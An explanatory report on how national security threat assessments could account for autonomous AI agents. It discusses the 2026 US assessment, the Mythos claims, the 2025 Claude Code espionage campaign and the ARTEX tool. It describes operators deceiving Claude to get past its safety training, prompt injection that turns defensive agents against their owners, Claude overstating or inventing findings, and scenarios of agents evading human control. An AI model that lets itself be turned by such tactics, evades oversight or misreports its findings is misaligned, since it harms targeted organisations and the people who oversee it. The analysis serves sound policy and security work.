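# How national security threat assessments should incorporate autonomous AI agents

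## How threat assessments are made and what an AI agent is

A national security threat assessment is an intelligence or security agency's written judgement of who or what could harm a country, by what means, how likely the harm is, and how confident the agency is in that estimate. Ministers, officials and commanders use these assessments to decide which networks to harden, which groups to watch and which crises to rehearse. The "who" is nearly always a person, a group or a state. AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks on a computer with little human direction, can be hard to fit into these categories. They now break into other people's networks, sometimes on behalf of a hostile group and sometimes without being told to. Specialists disagree about how assessments should account for them, and the disagreement is hard to follow without knowing how agencies reach their judgements.

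### Who writes threat assessments and who reads them

The best-known example is the US intelligence community's annual report on threats from around the world. Congress requires it from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies. ODNI's National Intelligence Council worked with every agency in the community on the latest edition, the *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026). The report is meant for policymakers, the armed forces, domestic law enforcement, Congress and the public, and the Council offers policymakers further detail in classified settings. It deals mainly with the coming year. Its stated purpose includes early warning of changes in "adversary intent and capabilities", and most of the method consists of assessing those two things.

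Britain's counterpart for computer attacks is the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. Its assessment team covers one subject at a time and often looks further ahead. *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026), for example, looks ahead to 2028. The team combines classified intelligence with industry knowledge, academic work and open sources. Industry knowledge matters a great deal for AI because the companies that run the models can see uses of them that no spy agency can.

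### Capability, intent, vulnerability and consequence

Public assessments seldom print a formula, but there is a standard one, and Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) sets it out in two lines:

Threat = Intent × Capability

Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence

A ransomware gang, for example, locks up a victim's files and demands payment to release them. It has intent because it wants money, and capability if it has the tools and skill. A hospital with an out-of-date server is vulnerable, and the consequence of an attack is cancelled operations. The hospital can't change the gang's motives, but it can update the server. The scheme can help show which term a government or hospital is able to change. The Federation's example is polio, where mass vaccination cut the risk enormously while the virus still existed.

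Analysts use different evidence to judge intent and capability. They infer intent from intercepted orders, informants, public statements and the pattern of past attacks. They infer capability from budgets, weapons tests and the traces of earlier operations. Intent and capability do not always match. ODNI judged in 2026 that Iran had a persistent intent to attack American networks, but also noted that Iran had struggled to respond in kind to Israeli cyber attacks during the June 2025 war.

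Because the terms multiply, the threat is zero if any term is zero. France has nuclear weapons that could destroy London, but British analysts do not worry about them because France has no intent to attack. This result is sensible for France but much less so for software that does damage nobody intended. Intent is also zero in that case, so the assessment shows no threat, whatever the software can do.

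The Federation warns against reading the formula as a literal equation. Attackers adapt to defences, for instance, so vulnerability and threat are not independent. That is fair, and no one should reject an assessment because a heuristic gives a wrong answer when one factor is zero. But the formula still leads analysts to look for people with motives.

### Likelihood words and confidence levels

After analysts decide what might happen, they must judge how likely it is. They mostly express likelihood in words. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) explains that few intelligence judgements rest on quantitative data, so a figure such as 55% would look more precise than it is. To stop readers from guessing what the words mean, the UK and the US tie them to probability ranges. The US ranges come from ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive that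 binds all US intelligence agencies.

| US term | US range | UK term | UK range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Remote chance | Above 0 to about 5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | About 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | About 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | About 40% to under 50% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely | About 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | About 80–90% |
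| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | About 95% to under 100% |

The American and British probability scales nearly match. An American analyst may call an event with a 44% chance "unlikely", but a British analyst would call it a "realistic possibility", which sounds much more alarming.

The NCSC's annual report of November 2026 contains a properly worded judgement. It held it "highly likely" that criminals would use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028, as reported by Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. The judgement gives an event, a target, a date and a likelihood of roughly 80 to 90%, so anyone will be able to check in 2029 whether the attack happened. No outcome could contradict the “AI might make ransomware worse” version, and the British guidance specifically advises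 analysts against using "might" in this way.

An analyst's confidence in an estimate reflects how well supported it is, which is separate from how likely the event is. Someone who has inspected a die and found it fair can have high confidence that a six is very unlikely, while someone who has never seen the die might guess the same likelihood with low confidence. Because readers easily confuse the two, ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. An analyst who wanted to add a confidence level to the ransomware judgement would therefore write a second sentence, such as "We have moderate confidence in this judgement, because the technology is changing quickly."

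British analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low after scoring the information they had, the rigour with which they examined it, and the complexity and volatility of the subject. The last of these matters a great deal for AI, where good sources can go out of date within months. American practice is looser. The National Intelligence University, the US agencies' own college, found that agencies had struggled to apply the rule on confidence because the directive never defined the levels, so analysts in different places interpreted them differently. The directive's 2015 text lists what confidence may rest on, such as the quantity and quality of sources, but still does not define the boundary between "moderate" and "high".

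Another American rule bears directly on AI agents: analysts must state any assumption their argument depends on and explain how the judgement would change if it proved wrong. For most of the history of computer intrusion, the assumption that somebody intended the intrusion was too obvious to write down.

### What an AI agent is

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out many steps towards a goal with little human direction, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, uses nearly the same definition. Its *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes agents from ordinary software by who picks the next step. An agent interprets what it reads and chooses its own actions, whereas ordinary software executes instructions that a programmer wrote in advance.

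In practice, an AI agent works in a loop. A person types a goal in plain words. A language model produces a command, surrounding software runs it, and the result goes back to the model as text. The model uses that result to produce another command, and the loop can repeat many times before the task is finished. No one has a list in advance of what the agent will do. The person who set the goal approved an outcome, but usually not the steps.

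The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, builds simulated company networks for them to attack. In April 2026, a model completed one of these attacks for the first time, against a small and weakly defended network. By December, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), two OpenAI models had broken through the institute's hardest network, Zero Energy, in every completed run, without human help. Zero Energy has stronger security controls, and its designers had not deliberately built in a way to break in. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed in every attempt.

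AISI ran these tests with the models' cyber safeguards switched off, so the figures do not show what an ordinary customer could get the public versions to do. The figures also come from a simulation and measure only capability, the one term of the formula that a laboratory can measure. The NCSC still took them seriously. Its *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) said that the progress of these models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations" and urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments, as reported in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026).

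Nineteen months earlier, the same agency had expected slower progress. NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, called fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks "unlikely" in that period, with skilled people still needed. On the British scale, "unlikely" means a chance of about one in four to one in three. The test results do not show that the NCSC was wrong, because events with a one-in-three chance happen often and breaking into a simulated network is not yet an advanced attack on a real one. The agency also warned in the same document that technical surprise was likely. But a government that read "unlikely" in 2025 and planned for three years of human hackers would now be planning for the wrong threat.

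### Three roles in a threat model

Every assessment is based on a threat model, a structured list of actors, their abilities and aims, the routes they might take and the targets they might hit. An AI agent can appear in that list as a hostile operator's tool, a source of harm that nobody ordered, or part of the state's own equipment that goes wrong.

The operator is the person, group or state that directs an agent. When a hostile operator uses an agent as a tool, most of the old method still works, because there is still somebody with a motive. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) judged that AI was unlikely to change hostile actors' goals fundamentally and highly likely to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of their work. The old method is less reliable for judging how quickly a group can gain ability. Analysts are used to groups that take years to recruit and train people,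 but a group that relies on agents can gain ability on the day a better model comes out, well before the next annual assessment. A record of clumsy past attacks also no longer tells analysts much about the next one. How far this has gone in practice is uncertain. British officials told Martin that software makers were finding and fixing far more flaws than before, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks that exploit them.

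Undirected action is a harmful act by an agent that no operator ordered or intended. Analysts cannot assess intent in the usual way because there are no orders to intercept, no grievance to trace and no hostile purpose to find evidence of. The actor is also uncertain, since the candidates include the user who set the task, the company that ran the agent and the agent itself. The Federation of American Scientists describes two camps. Those who regard AI as a powerful but normal technology see humans as the source of threat and AI as an amplifier. Those who expect AI systems to become much more autonomous think advanced ones could be threat actors themselves. The Federation also discusses control alongside capability and intent.

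Undirected action by an AI agent has no intent behind it, and in that respect it resembles hazards such as floods and power cuts. It differs from them in that an agent often tries another route when it is blocked, because working around obstacles is what makes it useful. The most extreme case of undirected action is loss of control, in which the people responsible for an AI system can no longer prevent, limit or reverse what it does.

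Governments are also deploying agents of their own. Britain has set aside £60 million for the first phase of Cyber Shield, a planned national network of AI agents that will detect and block attacks inside organisations across the country. If one of these agents mistook a hospital's traffic for an intrusion and cut it off, it would do real harm. The "actor" column of a threat assessment would not account for that harm, because the method covers outside adversaries and this agent belongs to the defender. The evidence would also be in the logs of the hospital and its suppliers, where foreign-intelligence analysts have little reason to look.

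Organisational theorists have studied failures of this sort for decades, and the Federation draws on two schools of thought. Normal accident theorists argue that where parts interact in complex ways and failures spread faster than operators can diagnose them, some accidents will happen however careful everyone is. High-reliability theorists argue that aircraft carriers and air traffic control have stayed consistently safe through discipline, constant monitoring and learning from near misses. The second view is more encouraging, but its best examples are single organisations under tight control, whereas Cyber Shield will spread agents from many suppliers across many organisations. Attackers can also induce failures through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text that an AI system will read, to turn a defender's agent against its owner. In 2025 the NCSC listed this technique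 as a working way into wider systems.

### Attribution and inadvertent escalation

Attribution is the work of finding out who carried out an attack. With AI agents, it involves three separate questions. Which model acted, and whose computers was it running on? Which operator, if any, directed it? Which state, if any, backed the operator?

Older intrusions raised similar questions, but identifying the hackers often helped investigators identify their employer. With an agent, each answer reveals less about the others. Investigators might establish that an American company's model carried out an intrusion without learning anything about the operator, who could be a customer anywhere. They might then trace the operator to a criminal group and still not know whether a government hired the group, tolerated it or had never heard of it. If the model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download and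 run its files, the developer has no record of the session. If nobody directed the agent's action, there is still a system to identify, but investigators who insist on finding a hostile operator or a sponsoring state may name one that was not involved.

Naming the wrong actor as responsible is dangerous because it can lead to inadvertent escalation. This happens when one side takes a step it doesn't consider escalatory, but the other side sees it as escalation and responds. Cold War governments guarded against this with hotlines and early-warning protocols, which work only if officials have time to use them before the next step.

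## The 2026 US threat assessment and the Mythos models

ODNI published its latest annual assessment on 18 March 2026, using information available up to 14 March. The 34-page document devotes about one page specifically to AI. Twelve weeks after it was published, a senior senator told a hearing that an AI model had broken into nearly all of America's classified systems. He probably overstated what had happened, but nothing in the assessment would have helped a reader judge his claim.

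### AI in the assessment

The page on AI is in a chapter on technological challenges, next to quantum computing, and is mostly about economic and military competition. China is the only rival ODNI names there. ODNI calls China the most capable competitor in AI and reports that it aims to overtake the United States as world leader by 2030. ODNI worries that China has the talent, data and government money to get ahead, but does not accuse it in that section of attacking anyone with AI.

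ODNI then lists military and intelligence uses of AI. It says AI has already influenced targeting in recent wars and could help to design weapons, affect cyber operations on both sides and make uncrewed vehicles more autonomous. The assessment's few other mentions of AI are brief and add little. One pairs AI with drones for surveillance and targeting, and another concerns China's efforts to rely less on American chips and AI.

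Two sentences deal with control. In one, ODNI writes that it is essential for humans to "maintain control of the machines and how AI is used". In the other, it warns that military and intelligence uses of AI need careful engineering to reduce the "risk of AI autonomy" before wide deployment, which seems to be advice about America's own systems. ODNI doesn't explain what an autonomous system might do wrong, or to whom. The document doesn't mention AI agents or the possibility that one might break into a network without orders.

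The AI section also contains none of the standard likelihood words. Elsewhere, ODNI judges that hostile hackers will "almost certainly" continue their operations and that Beijing will "probably" keep working towards unification with Taiwan short of war. The AI section warns of a risk and urges caution, but readers can't tell whether ODNI thinks a serious failure of human control has a 2% or a 50% chance of happening in the coming year, so they can't rank it against other threats.

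More surprisingly, the word AI never appears in the cyber section, which covers hackers from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, ransomware groups, other criminals and hacktivists. ODNI notes that ransomware groups are shifting to faster, high-volume attacks that security experts find harder to identify, but it doesn't discuss what has made the attacks faster.

Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, told the Senate Intelligence Committee when she presented the assessment that AI will "likely accelerate" cyber threats from states and criminals, with both attackers and defenders using it to work faster (*DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*, Gabbard, 2026). Her example was an August 2025 operation in which hackers used an AI tool to steal data from governments, health services and religious institutions in several countries and extort them. She also spoke of machines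 that "may threaten to autonomously violate the interests of the American people". No other official statement from that day comes as close to treating an AI system as a source of threat in its own right, but she did not say how likely this was or give an example of such a machine.

Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) described the extortion operation as "China-run". Gabbard's published statement mentions only "cyber actors" and names no country. The mistake is easy to make because the briefing links nearly every other attack to a state or a known group, but such a mistake could matter in a crisis.

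Defense One also compared the assessment with its two predecessors. In 2024 the intelligence agencies worried about AI-designed chemical weapons and about governments using generative AI to repress people abroad. In 2025 they noted Russian deepfakes and Russia's use of AI against drones. The 2026 edition gives AI more prominence than either, but contains almost nothing about election interference or disinformation, which drew much comment at the 2024 hearing. Defense One points out that the Trump administration had meanwhile been dismantling programmes to counter disinformation, and Gabbard told the committee that the assessment followed the priorities in the president's National Security Strategy. A subject may therefore be missing from the annual assessment for political reasons, and its omission doesn't show that the agencies consider the threat small.

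Not all outside reviewers saw a problem. The National Interest (2026) gave the assessment "a strong grade" for its analysis of the cyber landscape and its focus on China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, but criticized the agencies for hedging on specific cyber operations already under way. The agencies could address that criticism within the traditional method, by adding detail about the usual adversaries, and still leave out AI agents.

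Although ODNI's 2026 threat assessment focuses on adversaries, it already covers several harms that nobody intends. ODNI warns that Ebola and mpox could spread beyond Africa, that extreme weather will indirectly drive migration, and that Chinese patrols near disputed islands could cause accidents that lead to inadvertent escalation. The closest parallel to AI agents is its warning that advances in biotechnology could lead to the *unintentional* release of pathogens. A paragraph on AI agents that cause damage without orders could take the same form. Analysts would need enough evidence to write it, but not a new law or a new theory of intent.

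### The Mythos models and Warner's claim

By 21 April, less than five weeks after the assessment came out, the industries that American cyber officials are supposed to protect were worried about Mythos, a new model from the American AI company Anthropic. Anthropic had decided not to release it to the public because of, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), its unprecedented ability to find and exploit security flaws quickly. The company instead gave it to more than 40 companies and organisations so that they could test it and repair their own systems before others had anything similar.

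The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps secure American infrastructure such as banks and power plants, did not have access to the Mythos model, although other parts of the government were using it. Anthropic had briefed CISA on what the model could do. But an agency that has only been briefed cannot run the model against a copy of a power company's network to learn which defences fail, and has to take the developer's word for what the model can do.

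The intelligence agencies did get access to Mythos. On 11 June Senator Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said publicly that it "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours rather than weeks. He attributed the account to General Joshua Rudd, who heads both US Cyber Command and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and helps protect classified networks.

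Warner made the remark at a hearing of the Senate Banking Committee, of which he is also a member, though some outlets later mistakenly placed it at the Intelligence Committee. The wording comes from press reports because the official hearing page, Senate Banking Committee's *AI and the American Dream* (2026), lists only the title, date and witnesses. The witnesses were a lawyer from a technology trade association and three people from think tanks and research institutes. Nobody from the NSA or Anthropic was there to confirm or qualify the claim.

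Nine days earlier, President Trump had signed an order for the government to vet the most advanced models before release, but only if their developers agreed. Warner was arguing that such testing should be mandatory. A dramatic example helped his case, which is a reason to check how much it had been exaggerated, though not a reason to think he invented it.

The earlier account was probably much exaggerated. An unnamed US official gave a more modest one on 23 June, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). Anthropic and the intelligence agencies had tested the model together, and it had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but that did not mean it had been able to exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

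Exploiting a flaw takes much more than finding it. Suppose a program fails to check the length of what a user types into it. Someone reading the code may find that flaw in a few minutes. To exploit it, an attacker has to reach the program, craft an input that makes it run the attacker's commands, and get past any other defences around it. Classified networks are normally kept off the public internet, so even the first step is hard for an outsider. In the test, by contrast, the agencies ran the model against their own systems. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*, stresses that this was a red-team exercise, in which an organisation attacks its own defences to find weak points, and that nobody claimed any real system had been compromised.

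The *Economist* journalist Shashank Joshi quoted Warner accurately in an article, but social media users turned the quotation into "NSA confirms a breach". Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* traced the claim back and reported Joshi's correction. Joshi thought Warner shouldn't be read literally, because the result surely depended on using Mythos with other tools under very particular conditions, and he regretted printing the quotation without caveats.

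None of these accounts is strong evidence by an intelligence analyst's standards. Warner was repeating what a general had told him. The Associated Press relied on one anonymous official, whose employer had an obvious interest in calming people down. Joshi was making an informed guess. All three accounts are compatible with the claim that Mythos quickly found real flaws in some very sensitive government systems, which is still serious. In the terms of the standard formula, this is evidence about a model's capability and a network's vulnerability, but not about whether any hostile group has the same capability or could get near the network.

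Some experts thought the government was overrating Mythos. More than 100 cybersecurity specialists and executives, from companies including Adobe and Nvidia, wrote to the administration that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding flaws and turning them into working attacks, but "not uniquely good at these tasks". The Associated Press reported that many of them regularly used other models, including open-source ones, for security audits.

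The signatories wanted the government to lift restrictions on a tool they found useful, so they had a reason to play down its dangers. Their argument, if right, counts against singling out one company's model, but it also makes the wider threat look worse. If several models can do this work and some are free to download, hostile groups probably have access to one already. The AI Security Institute's later results with OpenAI's models are consistent with the signatories' claim, but they don't show whether it was already true in June.

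The Commerce Department imposed the restrictions on 12 June, the day after Warner's remark and three days after Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, a limited version of its new Mythos 5 model. The department ordered Anthropic to keep both models away from all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic complied by switching both models off for every customer. The government cited a national security concern but did not disclose what it was. The Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026) wrote in August that the concern was later described as a narrow "jailbreak", a way of talking a model out of its safety restrictions.

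During the suspension, Britain's AI Security Institute lost access to Mythos, according to Straight Arrow, and parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*). Until the suspension ended on 1 July, some of the analysts best placed to judge the danger had to work without the model, while criminals with an open-weight alternative were unaffected.

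### Whether a yearly document can keep up

The 2026 assessment may have omitted Mythos because of timing. ODNI stopped collecting information on 14 March, Mythos became a public concern in April, and the next annual assessment will not appear until 2027. A reader who relied on the March document would have missed the most important development in computer security that year.

Publishing the assessment's written cyber section every month would not have fixed its omission of AI. The AI-assisted extortion operation that Gabbard described to the Senate took place in August 2025, seven months before the assessment. Her office knew about the operation and considered it important enough to mention on the day of publication, but still left AI out of the written section.

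A yearly forecast also doesn't have to predict particular products. In March, an analyst could have written, for example, "It is likely that by March 2027 a criminal group will use an AI agent to break into an American hospital without a skilled hacker guiding each step." ODNI's rule on assumptions would also have required the analyst to state that the judgement depended on developers keeping their most capable models away from criminals. When Mythos appeared in April, a hospital or a senator could have asked whether that assumption still held. The judgement might have been wrong, but it would have remained useful after a new model came out.

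An annual document is too infrequent to alert people promptly when the odds change, but the agencies have quicker channels besides their classified briefings. In June the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a joint warning that frontier AI (the most capable models) could speed up both cyber attacks and cyber defence, as DiMolfetta reported. In October NSA (2026) joined the National Institute of Standards and Technology and others in advising organisations on how to prepare for and manage incidents related to what it calls "Super Intelligence".

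But warnings and advice of this kind don't update the assessment itself. A hospital may learn from them that it should repair its systems faster, but a finance minister, or a congressional committee dividing money between missile defence and network security, needs to know how much more likely a serious attack has become, and compared with what. In June the American public had no official estimate of that, only a senator's account of a conversation with a general and, twelve days later, an anonymous correction.

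Those twelve days are also the best argument for updating assessments slowly. An agency that had issued a revised assessment on 12 June, treating Warner's words as established, would have told the country that AI could easily breach its classified networks. Retracting that assessment would have been difficult. Straight Arrow quotes a fact-checker at NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, as saying that corrections rarely travel as far as the original claim. Agencies that update more quickly would therefore need a rule for how much evidence justifies an update. Supporters of an AI Threat Fusion Center, a proposed permanent body for this work, would face the same difficulty.

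The yearly assessment should probably be reserved for judgements about who could do what, with dates and likelihoods. Analysts could then revise individual judgements when something happens that they had said would change their minds. This would take much less work than writing the whole assessment more often, but it requires judgements to revise, and the 2026 edition contains hardly any about AI.

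### How allied agencies treat agents

British agencies have come closer to naming the problem. Ken McCallum, the director general of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, gave his annual threat speech in October 2025, five months before ODNI's assessment. He said MI5 had to start thinking about future risks from autonomous AI systems that may evade human oversight and control. He said he was not forecasting a Hollywood film and was generally optimistic about technology, but argued that AI might never "mean" harm and still cause it.

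That last point removes intent from the definition of a threat, a notable step for the head of an agency that has watched people with hostile intentions for more than a century. But this was only a speech. McCallum gave no likelihood or date, and an official in another department could not have used it to justify a budget change. He did establish that the subject is a matter for a security service as well as for regulators and companies.

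Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has done more detailed work on a narrower question. Its assessments of AI and computer attacks use the official likelihood scale, so readers can now see that its 2025 view of fully automated attacks needs to be revisited. ODNI's assessment can't be checked in the same way because it did not commit to a specific forecast. Publishing a forecast that turns out to be wrong may be embarrassing, but the next team can learn from it. The Centre's forecasts are still mainly about what hostile people will do with AI, so they mostly don't address McCallum's harder case.

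The Five Eyes allies have dealt with agents most directly in guidance. In spring 2026 their agencies published joint advice on adopting agentic AI, the usual name in government and industry for systems built from AI agents. The advice is for organisations that want to use agents themselves, and it focuses on the risks when an agent has too much access or somebody misleads it. Such advice can prevent real damage. If a hospital gives its scheduling agent no access to the pharmacy's records, the agent can't corrupt them, whether or not an attacker is involved.

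Agencies can advise against such failures without estimating how often they will happen, just as a security engineer can recommend a lock without knowing the burglary rate. But ministers deciding whether to fund a new assessment team, or to require companies to report incidents, do need such an estimate. At present the allied agencies put most of their knowledge of agents into advice for engineers, and most of their likelihood judgements into documents about hostile people. An assessment that covered agents properly would have to combine the two, for example by counting how often agents still did damage in organisations that followed the advice.

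### What security practitioners think

The people who write and use threat assessments may have views that the published documents do not reflect. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, surveyed some of them for *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026). Between 30 April and 15 July 2026, it collected answers from 111 people, including current and former officials, military officers and academic or technical experts. Of these, 87% had worked for the US government or still did, and the median respondent had ten years of government experience.

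Asked about threats from advanced AI to American security, 72% of survey respondents put adversarial misuse among their top three, more than chose any other threat. This supports ODNI's general habit of starting with adversaries, but it also makes the absence of AI from the cyber section harder to defend. Adversaries' use of AI to break into networks is the most traditional AI threat, and ODNI could cover it without changing its method. The second most common choice was automated disinformation, which had largely disappeared from the annual assessment since 2024.

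Loss of control was not one of the two highest-ranked threats, but the same people did not consider it remote. Their median estimate of the probability that AI will operate outside human control within ten years was 33%, and 87% of them put it at 10% or higher. One in four saw at least a 10% chance of an AI-caused global catastrophe by 2050. These answers are consistent with the ranking, because a general may see China's misuse of AI as the more pressing problem this year and still think there is a one-in-three chance of a worse one, loss of control, by 2036. An assessment that looks mainly at the next twelve months will tend to include China's misuse of AI and leave out loss of control.

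The answers varied widely around the median, with the middle half running from 15% to 75%. On ODNI's scale, the median would count as "unlikely", but that range runs from "very unlikely" to "likely". An analyst who reported only "unlikely" would give readers a false impression of agreement. A fair summary would also have to say that confidence was low. Some of the spread may come from respondents imagining different events, because the question's phrase "outside human control" could describe an agent that ignores a shutdown command for an hour or the end of human government.

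Respondents agreed somewhat more about how badly prepared institutions are. They saw the largest gaps in defence as institutional, naming the speed of response, legal frameworks and coordination ahead of technical shortcomings. Their top military concern was that AI would speed up decisions beyond commanders' ability to direct them. Asked whether operators could detect an agent that had exceeded its limits, intervene, and restore safe behaviour, about 48% answered that it "depends entirely on implementation", and 26% thought it would be difficult or impossible. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that respondents believed no institution has a mechanism for acting on a warning sign of lost control.

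An assessor weighing these results should consider that the respondents were not a random sample of the security community. More than 93% had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, and people who choose to work on AI risk are more likely than their colleagues to think it important. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has long campaigned about the dangers of advanced AI, supported the survey and was a partner in it. The researchers say they designed the sample to avoid a strong bias in either direction, but they can't know how the people who didn't respond would have answered. Even a random sample of 111 people would leave a margin of error of about eight percentage points on the 72% figure.

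The published averages are also harder to interpret because they combine answers given at different times. The survey was open during Warner's hearing, the export order and the first half of July, so someone who answered on 1 May had read very different news from someone who answered on 14 July.

The survey is better evidence about the profession than about AI. People who have worked in government know how slowly agencies coordinate, so their complaints about response times should be taken seriously. But that experience gives them no special insight into whether AI will escape human control by 2036, a question on which no one has a track record. An assessor could reasonably cite the 33% figure to show that the possibility is worth analysing, but should not adopt it as the assessment's answer.

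## Agents used by hostile operators: the 2025 espionage campaign and ARTEX

Practitioners in that survey named adversarial misuse more often than any other AI threat, and most of the public evidence about it comes from two cases. In 2025, hackers whom Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used its model against about thirty organisations. In 2026, criminals and state-backed groups around the world began using ARTEX, a free hacking tool that runs on almost any AI model. People chose the aims in both cases, so analysts can still assess the operators' intent, but it is harder to tell how much the agents added to the attacks.

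### The campaign Anthropic detected in September 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic's threat intelligence team noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Over the next ten days, the team mapped the operation, banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Anthropic published its account, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), in November.

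The targets were large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. A person started each campaign by entering a target. Anthropic estimated that agents then did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, including searching, breaking in and sorting stolen data. The agents often worked against several targets at once and kept records so that the work could resume days later.

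People chose the targets, approved the move from reconnaissance to breaking in, authorised the use of stolen passwords, and decided which data to take and keep. Anthropic estimated that each campaign needed perhaps four to six such decisions. In one example, the agents worked for one to four hours, and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the next step. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, estimated that the same work would have taken about ten people without the agents (CyberScoop, *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*).

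Anthropic derived the 80 to 90% figure from the pace, volume and pattern of activity it could see, so the figure would not include work the group did beforehand on its own computers. Klein said the hardest part of the system was building the software that directed Claude, and people had to do that. The need to build this software limits who can start such a campaign, but that limit mostly disappears if somebody gives the software away.

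Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting passwords that did not work or "discoveries" that were already public. The operators had to check its results, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Anthropic's summary first gave the speed of the attack as thousands of requests per second. A day later, the company corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second. An analyst who copied the original figure into an assessment would have overstated the speed by a factor of hundreds.

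The operators had deceived Claude about the purpose of the work, which got them past its safety training for a while. Anthropic eventually detected them through their sustained activity, which it could do because it ran and monitored the model they were using. It could not see what they did with anyone else's model.

### The attribution to China and the doubts about it

Anthropic assessed with "high confidence" that the Chinese state sponsored the group. Klein told CyberScoop that the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state groups, and that its targets matched the likely goals of China's Ministry of State Security. The hackers mostly kept office hours, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. Klein said there was further evidence he could not disclose. China's foreign ministry replied that Anthropic had made the accusation without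 evidence, according to the Washington Examiner's *State-sponsored Chinese hackers used American AI technology to carry out cybercrimes*.

The office hours are weak evidence, since an impostor could work the same hours. The overlap with known groups is stronger evidence, but outsiders cannot check it. Anthropic also found signs that the group had handed its access to other teams, which would fit a large organisation. A government analyst could reasonably treat Anthropic's evidence as one good source with a partial view, and look for others before adopting the company's level of confidence. Politicians moved faster, and on 26 November the House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) announced that three of its Republican chairmen had sent letters citing Anthropic's findings and asking Anthropic, Google and the security company Quantum Xchange to testify.

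Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, thought it odd that Chinese state hackers would use an American model whose developer was likely to notice them. She suggested that they wanted to be noticed, to send Washington a message. If so, an assessment that listed espionage as the only motive would be incomplete. A more mundane explanation is that Claude may have been better at the job than anything else the group had. The public evidence does not show which explanation is correct.

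Other critics complained that they could not verify the account. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, pointed out that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* explains that these are traces, such as the addresses of the attackers' computers, that let other victims recognise the same campaign. Klein answered that Anthropic had shared them privately. Jen Easterly, a former head of CISA, gave the company credit for disclosing the attacks but said that defenders still didn't know which tasks AI had accelerated or how often people had to intervene.

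The Stack reported that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of "scaring everyone with dubious studies" to get open-source models regulated out of existence. Anthropic benefits when people think its models are powerful, and such regulation would have hurt Meta, which gave away its Llama models, but neither company's interest is evidence about what happened.

Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* quotes Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, who found the 90% figure hard to believe and thought that existing scripts could achieve similar efficiencies. The article concluded that the case was significant whether Claude did 50% or 90% of the work. Either share would increase the threat, but the difference matters for estimating its size. If a group is limited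 by its people's time and agents take over a share *s* of the work, each person can run 1/(1 − *s*) times as many operations as before. A share of 50% doubles the number, 80% multiplies it by five, and 90% multiplies it by ten, which is close to Klein's estimate. Without knowing whether the share is 50% or 90%, an assessor can't tell whether a group of ten hackers can now do the work of twenty or a hundred.

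### ARTEX and the alerts of late 2026

ARTEX turns a language model into a hacking agent. The operator describes a goal in words, and agents carry it out with little further help. Greig (2026) traced its history in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'*. An account on GitHub, a website for sharing software, released it in August 2026 as a tool for penetration testing, in which specialists attack a system to find its weak points. The developer, whom press reports identified as the Chinese engineer Li Puhua, denied responsibility for crimes committed with it and eventually removed it. By then other people had copies, and a commercial version was available. ARTEX thus gave operators a ready-made tool for the part of the 2025 campaign that had taken the most human work.

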